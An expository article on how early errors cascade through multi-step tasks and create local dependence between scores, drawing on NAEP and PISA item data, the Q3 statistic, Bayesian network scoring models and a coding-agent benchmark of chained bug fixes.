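# Cascading failure, local dependence and rescue points in scenario-based tasks

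## How an early error spreads through a multi-step task

A scenario-based task is a set of linked steps or questions that share one continuing situation. For example, a ten-year-old might run a simulated experiment and then explain the result, or a trainee technician might repair a simulated computer network. An AI agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a code editor, might fix one bug after another in the same program. Test designers like these tasks because they resemble real work more closely than unconnected questions do, and because one task can yield many pieces of evidence.

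Error contamination occurs when an earlier error makes a later step harder or impossible. A chain of these effects is called a cascading failure. Contamination makes scores hard to interpret, because a pupil who loses three points may have three weaknesses or one weakness that led to all three losses.

### A greenhouse and a chain of bug fixes

In 2009 the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's recurring survey of school achievement, gave simulated science experiments to about 2,000 pupils in each of three grades. *NAEP 2009 Science Assessment Interactive Computer Tasks and Hands-on Tasks* (Buckley, 2012) describes the first of three experiments in Mystery Plants, a fourth-grade task set in a simulated greenhouse. Pupils first answered a question about how much sunlight plants need. They then put samples of "Plant A" in trays with different amounts of light,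 ran the simulation, and noted what happened to the leaves and flowers. Finally, they were asked to choose a conclusion about Plant A and support it with evidence. Fifty-nine percent knew at the start that different plants need different amounts of light, 80% ran the experiment correctly, and 36% backed their conclusion with evidence.

Buckley also reported how success on one step related to success on the next, which is rarer and more useful. Of all pupils, 59% gave the best opening answer; 49% then ran the experiment correctly and 10% did not. A full explanation followed for 47% of the first group (23 of the 49 points) and 20% of the second (2 of the 10 points), though rounding in the published figures means the second share could be anywhere from about 14% to 26%. Pupils who got the experiment wrong were less likely to explain it fully, possibly because filling the trays badly left them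 with poor results to explain.

Pupils' answers to the opening question show no such link to success in the experiment, and a wrong idea about sunlight does not change what is in the greenhouse. About 83% of the pupils with the best answer ran the experiment correctly, as did about 80% of those with no relevant knowledge.

The gap between 47% and 20% may overstate the effect of the early error, because pupils who mishandled the trays were probably weaker at science on average and might have written worse explanations even from perfect data. A faulty experiment also did not prevent success on every later step. Buckley reports that 93% of pupils correctly concluded that Plant A was a sun-loving plant, so at least 13% must have reached the right conclusion without a correct experiment. Some could have done so from prior belief alone. *Science in Action* (2012), published by NCES, the statistics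 agency that runs NAEP, reports that about 31% of pupils started out thinking that all plants grow best with more sunlight, which is true of Plant A.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence from coding. It collects chains of real bug fixes from open-source Python projects. An agent fixes the first bug, then starts on the second with its earlier edits still in the code. In a chain from a project called amaranth, the developers' own fix for the earlier bug changed four files. The agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. A later bug concerned two of those three files, and all eight of its tests failed. Jin and colleagues call this pattern overshoot. In a chain from another project, MONAI, the developers had changed five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report named, a pattern they call undershoot. A later test then failed even though the agent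 had made the right change to the file in question. The greenhouse percentages could not show that a score can be wrong in this way when the work on the later step is right.

### Local independence and local dependence

An observable is one scored piece of evidence from a task, such as whether a pupil set up the trays correctly or whether a patch passed its tests. Scorers use observables to infer ability, which they cannot see directly. Levy (2012), in *Psychometric Advances, Opportunities, and Challenges for Simulation-Based Assessment*, explains why designers want several observables from each task. Some simulated network repairs take a trainee a couple of hours, and a single pass or fail is little evidence to get from that much work.

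Levy illustrates the reasoning with made-up numbers. A person of high ability answers a certain question correctly with probability 0.9, and a person of low ability with probability 0.2, so a correct answer favours high ability by 9 to 2. If the person also gets a second question with the same properties right, multiplying the ratios gives 81 to 4, or about 20 to 1. This is valid only if the two answers are independent among people of the same ability. If the second answer simply followed from the first, it added no information, and the odds should stay at 9 to 2.

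That assumption is local independence: for test-takers of equal ability, success on one observable carries no information about success on another. Noventa, Spoto and colleagues (2026), in *On the Modeling of Local Dependence*, give its strong form as a product. With $X_i$ for the score on observable $i$ and $\theta$ for ability,

$$P(X_1 = x_1, \ldots, X_n = x_n \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i = x_i \mid \theta).$$

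In practice, analysts often use a weaker form of local independence, which requires only that every pair of observables have zero covariance at a given ability: $\text{cov}(X_i, X_j \mid \theta) = 0$. Oberski's *Local dependence LCA in R* gives the example of four diagnostic tests for one disease. Among healthy people, the four results should behave like separate flips of four biased coins. The same should hold among sick people, but with different biases.

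Local dependence is any association between observables that remains after ability is taken into account. Ignoring it can badly distort a model's results, as Oberski shows in a simulation. He generated results for 100 people on two good diagnostic tests and a coin flip, then entered the coin flip twice under different names. In the fitted model, the two copies appeared to be perfect indicators of disease and the good tests nearly useless. This happened because the copies always agree, and a model that assumes local independence can attribute agreement only to the variable being measured.

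Correlation between steps is not enough to establish local dependence, because differences in ability also produce correlation. Suppose a class answers Levy's two questions, half the pupils have high ability and half low, and the answers are fully independent within each half. Across the whole class, 55% get each question right. About 30% would get both right if the answers were unrelated, but 42.5% do, and the correlation is 0.49. Within either half, the correlation is zero. A good test should show this pattern. *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures* (Baghaei, 2008) states that items should correlate only through the trait that the test measures. The Mystery Plants figures cannot show whether the steps are locally dependent, because they compare pupils who gave the same opening answer, and those pupils can still differ widely in ability.

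Unlike a child, who would remember earlier attempts, an AI model can be run on the greenhouse task a hundred times from the same start. Each complete attempt, or rollout, then comes from a system of identical ability. If rollouts that succeed on step 1 are still more likely to succeed on step 2, differences in ability cannot be the reason.

### Shared context and chains

Local dependence within a task has two main sources. One is a shared context that helps or hurts every step, without any step affecting another. In Levy's example, a pupil who happens to know the subject of a reading passage does better on all the questions about it than their reading ability would predict. Similarly, a coding agent that misunderstands how a project is organised could do worse on every bug.

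The other source of dependence is a chain, in which one result feeds the next. Levy diagrams shared context as an extra hidden variable with arrows to all the observables in the task, and a chain as an arrow directly from one observable to another. He expects chain dependence to be the norm in complex simulations, since what a person does at one point so often depends on what they did before.

Han (2022), in *The effectiveness of weighted least squares means and variance adjusted based fit*, sets out formulas for both, following earlier work by Marais and Andrich. They start from the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability $\theta$ and the difficulty $b$ of the question:

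$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{e^{\theta - b}}{1 + e^{\theta - b}}.$$

Shared context changes the ability term in the formula from $\theta$ to $\theta + c\,\theta'$, where $\theta'$ is a second trait that matters only for this group of questions and $c$ is its weight. A chain instead changes the difficulty term for the next question, which becomes $b - d$ after a right answer and $b + d$ after a wrong one. In the extreme case, nobody who fails the earlier question passes the later one, so one cell of the two-by-two table of results is empty.

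The literature has several names for roughly this distinction. Han distinguishes trait dependence from response dependence. Noventa and colleagues list two other pairs, underlying versus surface dependence and combination versus order dependence, and warn that the pairs do not match exactly. Surface dependence, for instance, comes from questions that are similar in content or position, and one answer need not affect the next.

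The two sources are harder to tell apart from scores alone than the diagrams suggest. Noventa and colleagues cite a result that models with several traits can be empirically indistinguishable from models with one trait and local dependence. In *Assessing Local Item Dependence in Building Explanation Tasks*, Bao and Mislevy met this problem in a school biology test that asked pupils to make a claim and then give evidence for it. Getting the claim right may make the evidence easier to supply, which would be a chain. But giving evidence also takes a skill in scientific inquiry that making the claim does not, and a model with a single ability may fit badly for that reason. Bao and Mislevy point out that an analyst can always restore local independence in the model by adding more traits. The choice of model must therefore depend partly on knowledge of what the questions require.

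Routine checks of model fit may not help much with chain dependence either. Han simulated both chain and shared-context dependence and examined three standard fit indices. All three got worse as shared-context dependence grew, but under chain dependence two of them indicated perfect fit in all but one condition. Those two indices can therefore miss the kind of dependence that is the main concern in a multi-step task.

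### A worked example with three steps

Suppose a task has three steps, and everyone who takes it has the same ability. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 if the step before it was correct and 0.2 if it was wrong. Step 1 has a clean start, so its success rate is 0.8. (In Han's notation, steps 2 and 3 have difficulty equal to ability and $d \approx 1.39$, between the values of 1 and 2 that Han simulated.)

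Step 2 can succeed in two ways. Either step 1 was right and step 2 follows normally, or step 1 was wrong and the test-taker recovers:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

The same calculation for step 3 gives $0.68 \times 0.8 + 0.32 \times 0.2 = 0.608$. The steps look progressively harder, though they are equally hard from a correct start. The expected score is $0.80 + 0.68 + 0.608 = 2.09$ out of 3, compared with 2.40 for three independent steps that each have a 0.8 probability of success.

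Steps 1 and 2 are now correlated. Both succeed with probability 0.64, but if they were independent with the same success rates, that probability would be $0.8 \times 0.68 = 0.544$. Dividing the difference by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation of about 0.51. There are no differences in ability here, so they can't explain the correlation. Yet Levy's two questions, which had no contamination, produced a correlation of 0.49 in a mixed class. It is impossible to tell from the two correlations alone which test had the problem.

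Contamination does not, however, change the rate of full-task success, which counts an attempt only if every step is correct. If $n$ steps are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, all of them succeed with probability $p^n$, which here is $0.8^3 = 0.512$. With contamination the probability is still 0.512, because contamination starts only after an error, when the attempt has already failed. The 0.2 therefore doesn't enter the calculation.

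| Steps correct | Probability with contamination | Probability with independent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.384 |
| 1 | 0.168 | 0.096 |
| 0 | 0.128 | 0.008 |
| Expected score | 2.09 | 2.40 |

Contamination leaves the probability of a full score (the top row) unchanged but shifts the other scores downwards. A score of zero becomes sixteen times as likely. Contamination therefore reduces only partial credit, the points given for the steps that did succeed when others failed.

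The total score also becomes noisier. At fixed ability, its standard deviation is about 1.09. An analyst who knew the three success rates but assumed independence would calculate 0.78 and considerably overestimate the score's precision, because three steps that fail together provide less evidence about ability than three that fail separately.

Baghaei found a comparable distortion in a real language test in which 160 people filled 25 gaps in each of four passages. People's measures spanned 5.3 units of the ability scale when the gaps were analysed as 100 separate questions, but 4.5 when each passage was analysed as one composite item. The two sets of measures were almost linearly related, but at a hypothetical pass mark four people would have passed on the first analysis and failed on the second. Gaps in a shared passage probably involve both sources of dependence, so this is not a pure case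 of a chain.

In the rule $p^n$, $p$ should be the success rate from a correct state. Multiplying the observed success rates for each step instead, $0.80 \times 0.68 \times 0.608$, gives 0.33, far below the true 0.512, because those rates already include the effects of earlier failures.

Shared context breaks the rule in the opposite direction. Suppose there is no chain, but half of all attempts happen in a favourable context where each step succeeds with probability 0.9, and half in an unfavourable one where it succeeds with probability 0.7. The average step rate is still 0.8 and the expected score is still 2.40, but full-task success rises to 0.536 because the favourable context makes every step in an attempt more likely to succeed. In these two examples, the chain lowers only partial credit, while shared context raises only full-task success.

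The coding results closely resemble the chain. Jin and colleagues tested seven models across three agent set-ups. On average, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they started from their own earlier work. The share of chains with every bug fixed fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%.

In the three-step example, full-task success would not have fallen at all. One likely reason for the difference is that the example treats each step as either right or wrong and assumes that a right step causes no problems for later ones. In code, Jin and colleagues note, the tests for one bug can miss damage that the fix leaves for later ones, so a step can get full marks and still contaminate the next. When that happens, an early step can lower full-task success even though it was marked right.

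### What designers do about it

Designers can return the test-taker to a workable path after an error. In a human test, this is done by a rescue, as in PISA's 2015 assessment of collaborative problem solving. For an agent, it is done by an oracle reset, which starts a later step from a known correct state. Designers can also use follow-through scoring, which gives credit for a later step that is correct given the earlier wrong result. They can handle the dependence between steps statistically, by combining the linked observables into one composite item with several score levels or by building the link into the scoring model. Or they can leave the dependence in and report it, on the view that dealing with one's own earlier mistakes is part of the job.

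## NAEP and PISA question sets: what ignoring dependence costs

The designers of NAEP's Technology and Engineering Literacy assessment (TEL) expected from the start that many measures taken from the same scenario would be interdependent, so they also planned blocks of separate questions to keep the test reliable. Under the plan in the National Assessment Governing Board's *Types of Tasks and Items*, a long scenario would take an eighth-grader about 25 minutes and yield 10 to 15 measures of performance.

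A 25-minute block of separate questions would also hold about 10 to 15, according to the Board's *Technology and Engineering Literacy Assessment and Item Specifications for the 2014 NAEP*. On those figures, a scenario produces as many scores as such a block, and its statistical disadvantage comes from the dependence between its scores.

NAEP's *About the TEL Assessment* reports that the 2018 pool held 15 scenario tasks and 77 separate questions, and that each pupil worked through two half-hour sections. Some pupils had only scenario tasks in both sections, so the separate questions could not offset the effects of dependence for them. Those questions still made the national results more stable, and TEL was meant to produce only national results. TEL ran only in 2014 and 2018. *Governing Board Decides to Sunset the NAEP Technology and Engineering Literacy Assessment* (2023) announced that the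 Board had voted in August 2023 to end TEL and had cancelled the round planned for 2028.

### What item writers had to do

Under the specifications, writers should minimise the dependence between one part of a task and the next. In the example given, pupils assemble a virtual wind turbine, test combinations of blades and generators, and use the results to recommend one. A pupil who runs the tests badly has little to base a recommendation on. The suggested remedy is to score the pupil's own tests, then have every pupil instead interpret data that someone else collected from different blades and generators. The aim is that mistakes in the first part "are not carried forward into the second part of the task". In Mystery Plants, this design would have prevented a badly filled tray from spoiling the explanation.

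A sample scenario on school bus routes partly follows this advice. Pupils draw a route in the first question, then get a different route to improve in the second. In the third they design a system of three routes, and later tasks use data from that system, so a poor design could still make those tasks harder. The Board says writers can achieve some independence by dividing a scenario into segments, but accepts that interdependence is "difficult to avoid".

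Iguana Home, a 30-minute task from 2014 that NAEP has released, uses this approach. Pupils read about iguanas and then fix a wire-mesh cage for Iggy, a class pet. In the first step, Iggy will not leave the heat lamp. Sixty-seven percent of pupils recognised that the cage was too cold, but only 12% picked a stronger lamp as the best of four solutions and explained why. In the second step, Iggy is awake at night. At the start of the third, all pupils learn that the cage is still too cold, so even those who misread Iggy's behaviour in the first step now know the problem. They then consider adding plastic sides or a plastic top. The last step asks whether a second bowl of water or an automatic misting system would better prevent dehydration, and 46% of pupils answered and explained this correctly.

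NAEP also published joint results for three questions in the second step. They show that 56% of pupils both identified the requirement that the cage failed to meet and correctly predicted the effect of a design change. Another 26% got only the identification right, 9% only the prediction, and 8% neither. The correlation between the two answers is about 0.12. Differences in ability probably explain part of that, so the first answer can have had only a small effect on the second.

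The third question, which asked how a set of changes would solve the problem, was more closely tied to the other two. About 70% of pupils who got both earlier questions right earned at least partial credit on it, compared with roughly a quarter of those who got both wrong. Like the greenhouse percentages, these figures are not adjusted for ability.

Statisticians merged very few items when they scaled the answers to NAEP's technology and engineering literacy (TEL) assessment. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Treatment of Items in NAEP Assessments* explains that NAEP sometimes combines related questions into a composite item, which it calls a "cluster item", to reduce dependence. According to its *Number of items as defined after scaling, technology and engineering literacy*, the 2014 TEL assessment had 231 items before scaling and 227 after. Statisticians dropped one item because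 it fitted the model poorly. Merging accounts for the other three, so at most six items went into clusters.

That may have been all the merging the data required. However, the checks listed in the agency's *Treatment of Items in NAEP to Avoid Violations of Assumptions* mostly cover how well each question fits the model and whether different groups of pupils find it unusually hard. These checks can miss dependence, because a question can look normal by itself even when responses to it are linked to responses to its neighbour.

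### Yen's causes and the Q3 statistic

The psychometrician Wendy Yen listed the causes of local dependence in a 1993 paper, *Scaling Performance Assessments*. Some arise from the testing session, such as tiredness, practice, outside help or a shortage of time that makes pupils miss the last few questions. Others arise because questions share a passage, topic or format. Scoring can also add dependence, such as when one lenient marker grades all of a pupil's answers.

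Scenario tasks are especially likely to include chained questions, which Yen calls item chaining, and questions that ask pupils to explain an answer they have just given. Dependence can also be negative, because a pupil who spends extra time and effort on one question has less left for the next.

Yen had already proposed a way to detect dependence in 1984, the Q3 statistic. It takes one pair of questions at a time:

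1. Fit a model to all the answers, which gives an estimated ability $\hat\theta_p$ for each pupil $p$.
2. Use the model to calculate $P_i(\hat\theta_p)$, the probability that this pupil gets question $i$ right.
3. Subtract it from the actual score $x_{pi}$, which is 1 or 0. The difference is the residual, $d_{pi} = x_{pi} - P_i(\hat\theta_p)$. If the model predicts 0.7, a right answer leaves a residual of 0.3 and a wrong answer leaves −0.7.
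4. Correlate the residuals for question $i$ with those for question $j$ across all pupils. This correlation is Q3.

Analysts commonly check any pair of questions with a residual correlation (Q3) above 0.2, which is a weaker dependence than it may sound. Suppose 1,000 pupils of equal ability have a 0.7 chance of answering each of two questions correctly. About 490 will get both right if their answers are independent, and about 532 if the residual correlation is 0.2.

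The baseline for Q3 is below zero, because the same answers supply both the ability estimates and the residuals. In the Rasch model, the usual estimate of a pupil's ability is the one at which the predicted total equals the actual total, so each pupil's residuals add up to zero. If one residual is high, the others must be low on average. For $n$ questions with equally variable residuals, the average correlation between them is $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.11 for ten questions. A raw Q3 of 0.10 on a ten-question test is therefore about 0.21 above average. Analysts often subtract the average Q3 of all pairs and call the result adjusted Q3.

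A value past the threshold is a reason to read the two questions, but it doesn't prove that they are dependent. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which validates a test, found two pairs of questions with adjusted values beyond ±0.2 (0.24 and −0.23). The researchers were not concerned about the negative pair because of its sign and the questions' content.

*An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017), an analysis of a physics and astronomy test, gives a much clearer case. Questions 18 and 19 had a Q3 of 0.51, because knowing the answer to one made the other easier. Other pairs with high values were also chained, and the researchers turned such pairs into composite items. But question 23 had high values with several others, and the researchers could not work out why. Q3 shows that answers to two questions are still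 correlated after the model has accounted for ability, but not which of Yen's causes is responsible.

### PISA's grouped questions

PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, has long grouped questions around a shared text, table or problem. Psychometricians call such a group a testlet. Unlike the later steps of a simulation, the questions in a testlet need not use a pupil's earlier answers, so they give some idea of how much dependence a shared context creates on its own. PISA's chat-based test of collaboration is designed differently.

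The most thorough study of this topic is a doctoral thesis by Skuza (2018), *Local item independence in large scale international assessments*. It covers the mathematics, reading and science questions from five rounds of PISA, 2000 to 2012. Skuza used a method similar to Q3, fitting a factor model in which ability explains the correlations between questions, then examining the correlations left over. Skuza took those larger than 0.1 in either direction, pooled the results across rounds, and used regression to find which features of a pair of questions predicted dependence.

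PISA questions violated local independence, but the dependence did not simply follow which questions shared a text. Most of the questions in some testlets depended on one another, while other testlets showed no dependence despite their common material. Some pairs from different testlets were also dependent. Positive dependence was as common in mathematics as in reading, although reading had more testlets with several questions, and it was less common in science. In mathematics, the predictors of dependence included the difference in difficulty between two questions and the branch of mathematics they came from. Part of the dependence in science arose because several questions required the same skill, offering a scientific judgement.

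Skuza also found more negative dependence than positive. Some of it might reflect pupils rationing their effort, as Yen had suggested, but Skuza thinks most of it is more likely an artefact of the positive dependence inside testlets. The sum-to-zero rule can produce this effect. Suppose a test has two testlets of two questions each. If a pupil does unexpectedly well on both questions in the first, the residuals for the second must be negative overall to balance them, even if nothing about the first testlet made the second harder.

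Several testlets showed dependence in every round that used them, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Results varied more by country: among 24 OECD countries, Greece often had high dependence within testlets, while Finland, Japan and Korea had more dependence between testlets. Curriculum, teaching or the way schools ran the test could contribute to these differences. Designers therefore have to check pairs of questions for dependence, possibly country by country, because counting the questions that share a text is not enough.

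### The effective number of measures

Residual correlations of 0.1 or 0.2 look small, but they add up quickly when every measure in a task shares them. Take $n$ measures from one person. Each has noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise in any two has correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)r\bigr].$$

The average of $m$ independent measures would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent measures that would be equally precise:

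$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

For ten measures and $r = 0.2$, this is $10/2.8$, or about 3.6. A correlation at the usual threshold for concern therefore removes the equivalent of more than six of the ten measures.

| Measures in the task | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 1.9 |

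Adding more questions to the same scenario does not help much. As $n$ grows, $m$ approaches $1/r$, so at a correlation of 0.2 the questions in the iguana scenario can never give more information than five independent ones, however many there are. Going from ten questions to twenty raises the effective number from 3.6 to 4.2. Putting the ten extra questions in a second, unrelated scenario would raise it to 7.1.

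The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated, which suits a shared context better than a chain, where neighbouring steps are usually the most closely linked. It also accounts only for noise, whereas an early error that affects later steps may make the total depend more strongly on ability, which would recover some of the lost information. With those reservations, the same comparison of variances suggests that the three steps of the chain in the previous section are equivalent to about 1.6 independent steps.

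### Reliability and test construction

An analyst who ignores the dependence does not merely fail to notice this loss. The test will seem better than it is. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability, and analysts usually estimate it from how strongly the questions correlate with one another. Suppose a whole test consists of one ten-question scenario. Differences in ability alone would give any two questions a correlation of 0.2, and the remaining 80% of each question's variance has a residual correlation of 0.2. The observed correlation is then $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$. An analyst who attributes all of it to ability will calculate a reliability of

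$$\frac{10 \times 0.36}{1 + 9 \times 0.36} \approx 0.85.$$

The true figure is about 0.47. Pupils who happen to know about iguanas do consistently well across the scenario, and the analyst mistakes that consistency for accurate measurement of a general skill.

*Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018) lists several consequences of ignoring dependence, including overestimated reliability, biased estimates of the questions' properties, such as difficulty, and errors in equating, which puts scores from different versions of a test on one scale. Sideridis (2011) gives a small example of bias in difficulty in *The Effects of Local Item Dependence on Estimates of Ability*. Ninety-four psychology students solved tangram puzzles, in which flat pieces fit together to make a shape. Once the model allowed for a link between the fourth and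 fifth puzzles, the estimated difficulty of the fifth fell. This resembles the three-step chain, in which equally hard steps appeared to get harder.

Dependence also limits how much precision TEL's separate questions can add. Suppose a test combines a ten-measure scenario, with $r = 0.2$, and ten independent questions, all equally informative when taken singly. If every score counts equally, the total is worth about 10.5 independent measures, hardly better than the ten separate questions alone, because the scenario has half the weight but contributes much more than half the noise. Giving the scenario less weight, in line with its lower precision, would raise the total's worth to about 13.6 measures. Finding the right weight takes a model that represents the dependence. The scenario may still deserve its place because, as the Board says, it looks more like real work.

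### Passing and failing

Noise in scores matters most to test-takers when a test has a pass mark. Rubright (2018), in *Impact of Both Local Item Dependencies and Cut‐Point Locations on Examinee Classifications*, simulated tests with dependent questions and counted how often people landed on the wrong side of the mark. Accuracy depended on both the strength of the dependence and the location of the pass mark. So did sensitivity, which can be read here as the share who pass among those who deserve to, and specificity, the share who fail among those who deserve to.

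Dependence between questions can make pass/fail decisions less accurate. Suppose a scenario has ten questions and a pass mark of six, and it shifts a pupil's chance of success on all ten together, enough to produce a correlation of 0.2 between questions (a beta-binomial model). A pupil who averages seven right answers over many such scenarios should pass, but fails 15% of the time if the questions are independent and 26% of the time if they are dependent. A pupil who averages four should fail, but passes by luck 17% of the time with independent questions and 29% with dependent ones.

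Ignoring dependence may also bias ability estimates. Rubright starts from earlier findings that analysts who ignore it overestimate low abilities and underestimate high ones. If so, a low pass mark would tend to pass candidates who should fail, and a high one would tend to fail candidates who should pass.

That seems to conflict with Baghaei's finding that ignoring dependence in a language test spread people further apart. The two results may be compatible, because many models fix the overall spread of ability in advance. If luck on particular passages accounts for part of that spread, less is left for real differences, and able people are placed, on average, below their true ability. Baghaei's analysis had no fixed spread and no true abilities to compare with, so the extra variation made the scale longer.

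### When the harm is small

A single dependent pair barely lowers the effective number of questions. If one pair among ten questions has a residual correlation of 0.2 and the rest are independent, the effective number is 9.6. The testlets in which Skuza found no dependence need no correction, even though their questions share a text.

The effect of ignoring dependence also varies with how the scores are used. A national average smooths out the luck of individual pupils, provided that they do not all get the same few scenarios. Reports of how many pupils reach a standard are less safe, because an analyst who gets the spread of scores wrong will also get the tails wrong. The Board's *Technology and Engineering Literacy* reports that 43% of all pupils reached TEL's Proficient level in 2014, but only 5% of English language learners did. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve, and ignoring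 dependence widens it by a tenth. A true 43% would then barely change, to 43.6%, but a true 5% would appear as 6.7%, an increase of a third.

Dependence can be very low in AI benchmarks made of unconnected questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calculated Q3 for several of them. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, the average Q3 was 0.004, and about 1% of question pairs had an adjusted Q3 above 0.2. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average was 0.002, and 0.2% of pairs exceeded that threshold. The researchers suspect that the few high values come from shared templates or overlapping topics.

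Even a very weak link between questions can make a long benchmark much less precise than its length suggests. Forty questions with an average residual correlation of 0.004 give about as much precision as 35 independent ones, a loss most users could ignore. A thousand such questions would give only as much as about 200 independent ones, if the average reflects real dependence and not slight misfit in the model.

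## The ETS Bayesian network study: four ways to model dependence within a task

Scorers can build the dependence between steps into the model they use to estimate ability. In *Bayesian Network Models for Local Dependence Among Observable Outcome Variables*, Almond, Mulder and colleagues (2006) compared three models that do this with one that ignores the dependence. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US test developer, published the report, and a journal version followed (Almond, Mulder and colleagues, 2009). All four models led to very similar conclusions about students once they were fitted successfully.

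### Boxes, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network is a diagram of boxes and arrows. Some boxes stand for things scorers cannot see, such as skill in designing experiments, and others for observables, such as whether a pupil filled the plant trays correctly. An arrow from one box to another means the state of the first affects the probabilities for the second. Each box has a table that gives those probabilities for every combination of states in the boxes that point to it. Uglanova (2021), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks in Educational Assessment*, explains that such networks divide ability into a few levels, such as low, moderate and high, and that designers usually draw the arrows before looking at any data. When a response is scored, Bayes' theorem is used to update the probability of each level, as in Levy's example, where a correct answer favoured high ability by 9 to 2.

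In the scheme in *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013), ability must account for any association between scores from different tasks, but designers can let scores from the same task depend directly on one another as well as on ability.

### The four patterns

The simplest pattern, "no context," has arrows from ability to each observable and none between the observables. It suits questions that have little in common except the skill they test.

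The compensatory context pattern adds a hidden box for knowledge specific to the task, such as familiarity with iguanas, with an arrow to every observable in that task. Ability and this knowledge can each make up for a lack of the other. The pattern suits a scenario in which background knowledge helps but pupils can manage without it.

The guide to CPTtools, a software package for building these probability tables, gives a formula for the compensatory rule. It first places each level of ability and context on a numerical scale. With two levels, high is 0.674 and low is −0.674, the midpoints of the top and bottom halves of a standard bell curve. It then combines ability $\theta$ and context $c$, using weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a difficulty $b$, and converts the result into a probability:

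$$Z = \frac{w_1\theta + w_2 c}{\sqrt{2}} - b, \qquad P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.7Z}}.$$

Inhibitor context has the same boxes and arrows but a different table. The pupil needs a minimum level of the task-specific knowledge, and having more makes no difference. The guide's example is a mathematics problem written in English. A pupil who can't understand the question can only guess, while for everyone else success depends on mathematics alone. CPTtools leaves this rule out, partly because the rule is hard to extend to more than two factors.

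The cascading pattern removes the hidden context and adds an arrow from each observable to the next. It suits tasks in which each step depends on the one before, such as an experiment whose results pupils must then explain. Almond and colleagues call it compensatory cascading, so the table below uses the compensatory formula with the previous result in place of context. All weights are 1, the difficulty is 0, and a pupil below the inhibitor threshold has a 10% chance of guessing correctly. "Favourable" means a helpful context, a threshold met or a correct previous step, depending on the column.

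| Ability | Context or previous step | No context | Compensatory context | Inhibitor context | Cascading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Favourable | 76% | 84% | 76% | 84% |
| High | Unfavourable | 76% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Low | Favourable | 24% | 50% | 24% | 50% |
| Low | Unfavourable | 24% | 16% | 10% | 16% |

The compensatory and cascading columns match, but the models behave differently over a whole task. In the compensatory model a pupil's context stays the same throughout, while in the cascading model one success returns the pupil to the favourable row.

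### The Mantel-Haenszel check

Because these networks sort pupils into levels of ability, Almond and colleagues could test for local dependence with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, a standard method for finding an association between two things within matched groups. The analyst makes a two-by-two table of results for each ability level, then combines the tables into one odds ratio. If $a$ pupils at a level get both observables right, $d$ get both wrong, $b$ and $c$ get only one right, and $n$ is the total at that level, the combined ratio is

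$$\frac{\sum ad/n}{\sum bc/n},$$

where each sum runs over the ability levels. Local independence gives a ratio of about 1.

In a hypothetical example using the first two steps of the cascade, the first step depends only on ability, and 76% of high-ability pupils and 24% of low-ability pupils get it right. Of 100 high-ability pupils, about 64 get both steps right, 12 only the first, 12 only the second and 12 neither. For 100 low-ability pupils, the numbers are 12, 12, 12 and 64. The odds ratio combined across the two groups is 5.3, and its significance test gives about 21, far above the usual threshold of 3.8. Putting all 200 pupils in one table would give a ratio of 10, because that table mixes the effect of the chain with the difference in ability.

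The check depends on how accurately pupils are grouped. Suppose half the pupils in the "high" group have a 90% chance on each of two unrelated questions and the other half have a 70% chance. The odds ratio within the group is then 1.4, even though neither question affects the other. Scorers also have to estimate who belongs in which group, often from the same answers they are testing for dependence.

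Even so, the method compares well with others. In *Detecting local item dependence*, a modified Mantel-Haenszel test seemed the best of several pairwise statistics for deciding whether two items are dependent, and Yen's Q3, the correlation of residuals, was among the best for ranking pairs from most to least dependent.

### Why ignoring dependence often worked

Almond and colleagues tried the four patterns on simulated and real data. Local dependence could cause problems in calibration, when the analyst estimates the probability tables from students' answers, but adding a context variable did not reliably fix them. The no-context model appeared more stable than the compensatory one, and using it did not significantly reduce how accurately the test classified students.

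The instability probably arises because analysts can't observe the context and have only a few scores per task from which to infer it. A task with two observables has nine unknowns, which are the four probabilities in each observable's table and the share of pupils with a favourable context. Even if the analyst knew every pupil's ability level, the answers would supply only six independent proportions, three for each level, so many different sets of tables would fit equally well. A formula like the one above helps by reducing each table to two weights and a difficulty.

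An example helps explain the similar classifications. Suppose half of all pupils have high ability, and pupils' answers follow the cascading table. The next table shows the probability that a pupil has high ability, given their results on three steps. The no-context model has the correct success rate for each step but ignores the links between steps.

| Results on steps 1, 2 and 3 | No context | Cascading |
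|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 97% | 90% |
| Right, right, wrong | 76% | 63% |
| Right, wrong, right | 76% | 76% |
| Wrong, right, right | 76% | 62% |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 24% | 38% |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 24% | 24% |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 24% | 37% |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 3% | 10% |

Both models always rate the same level as more likely, so a scorer who only wants to sort pupils into two groups can use either. But the no-context model's probabilities are usually too extreme. It gives a pupil with three errors a 3% chance of having high ability, when the true figure is 10%. The cascading model gives less weight to errors that follow other errors. A failure counts against high ability by about 3 to 1 when it comes straight after a success, but by only 1.7 to 1 when it comes after another failure.

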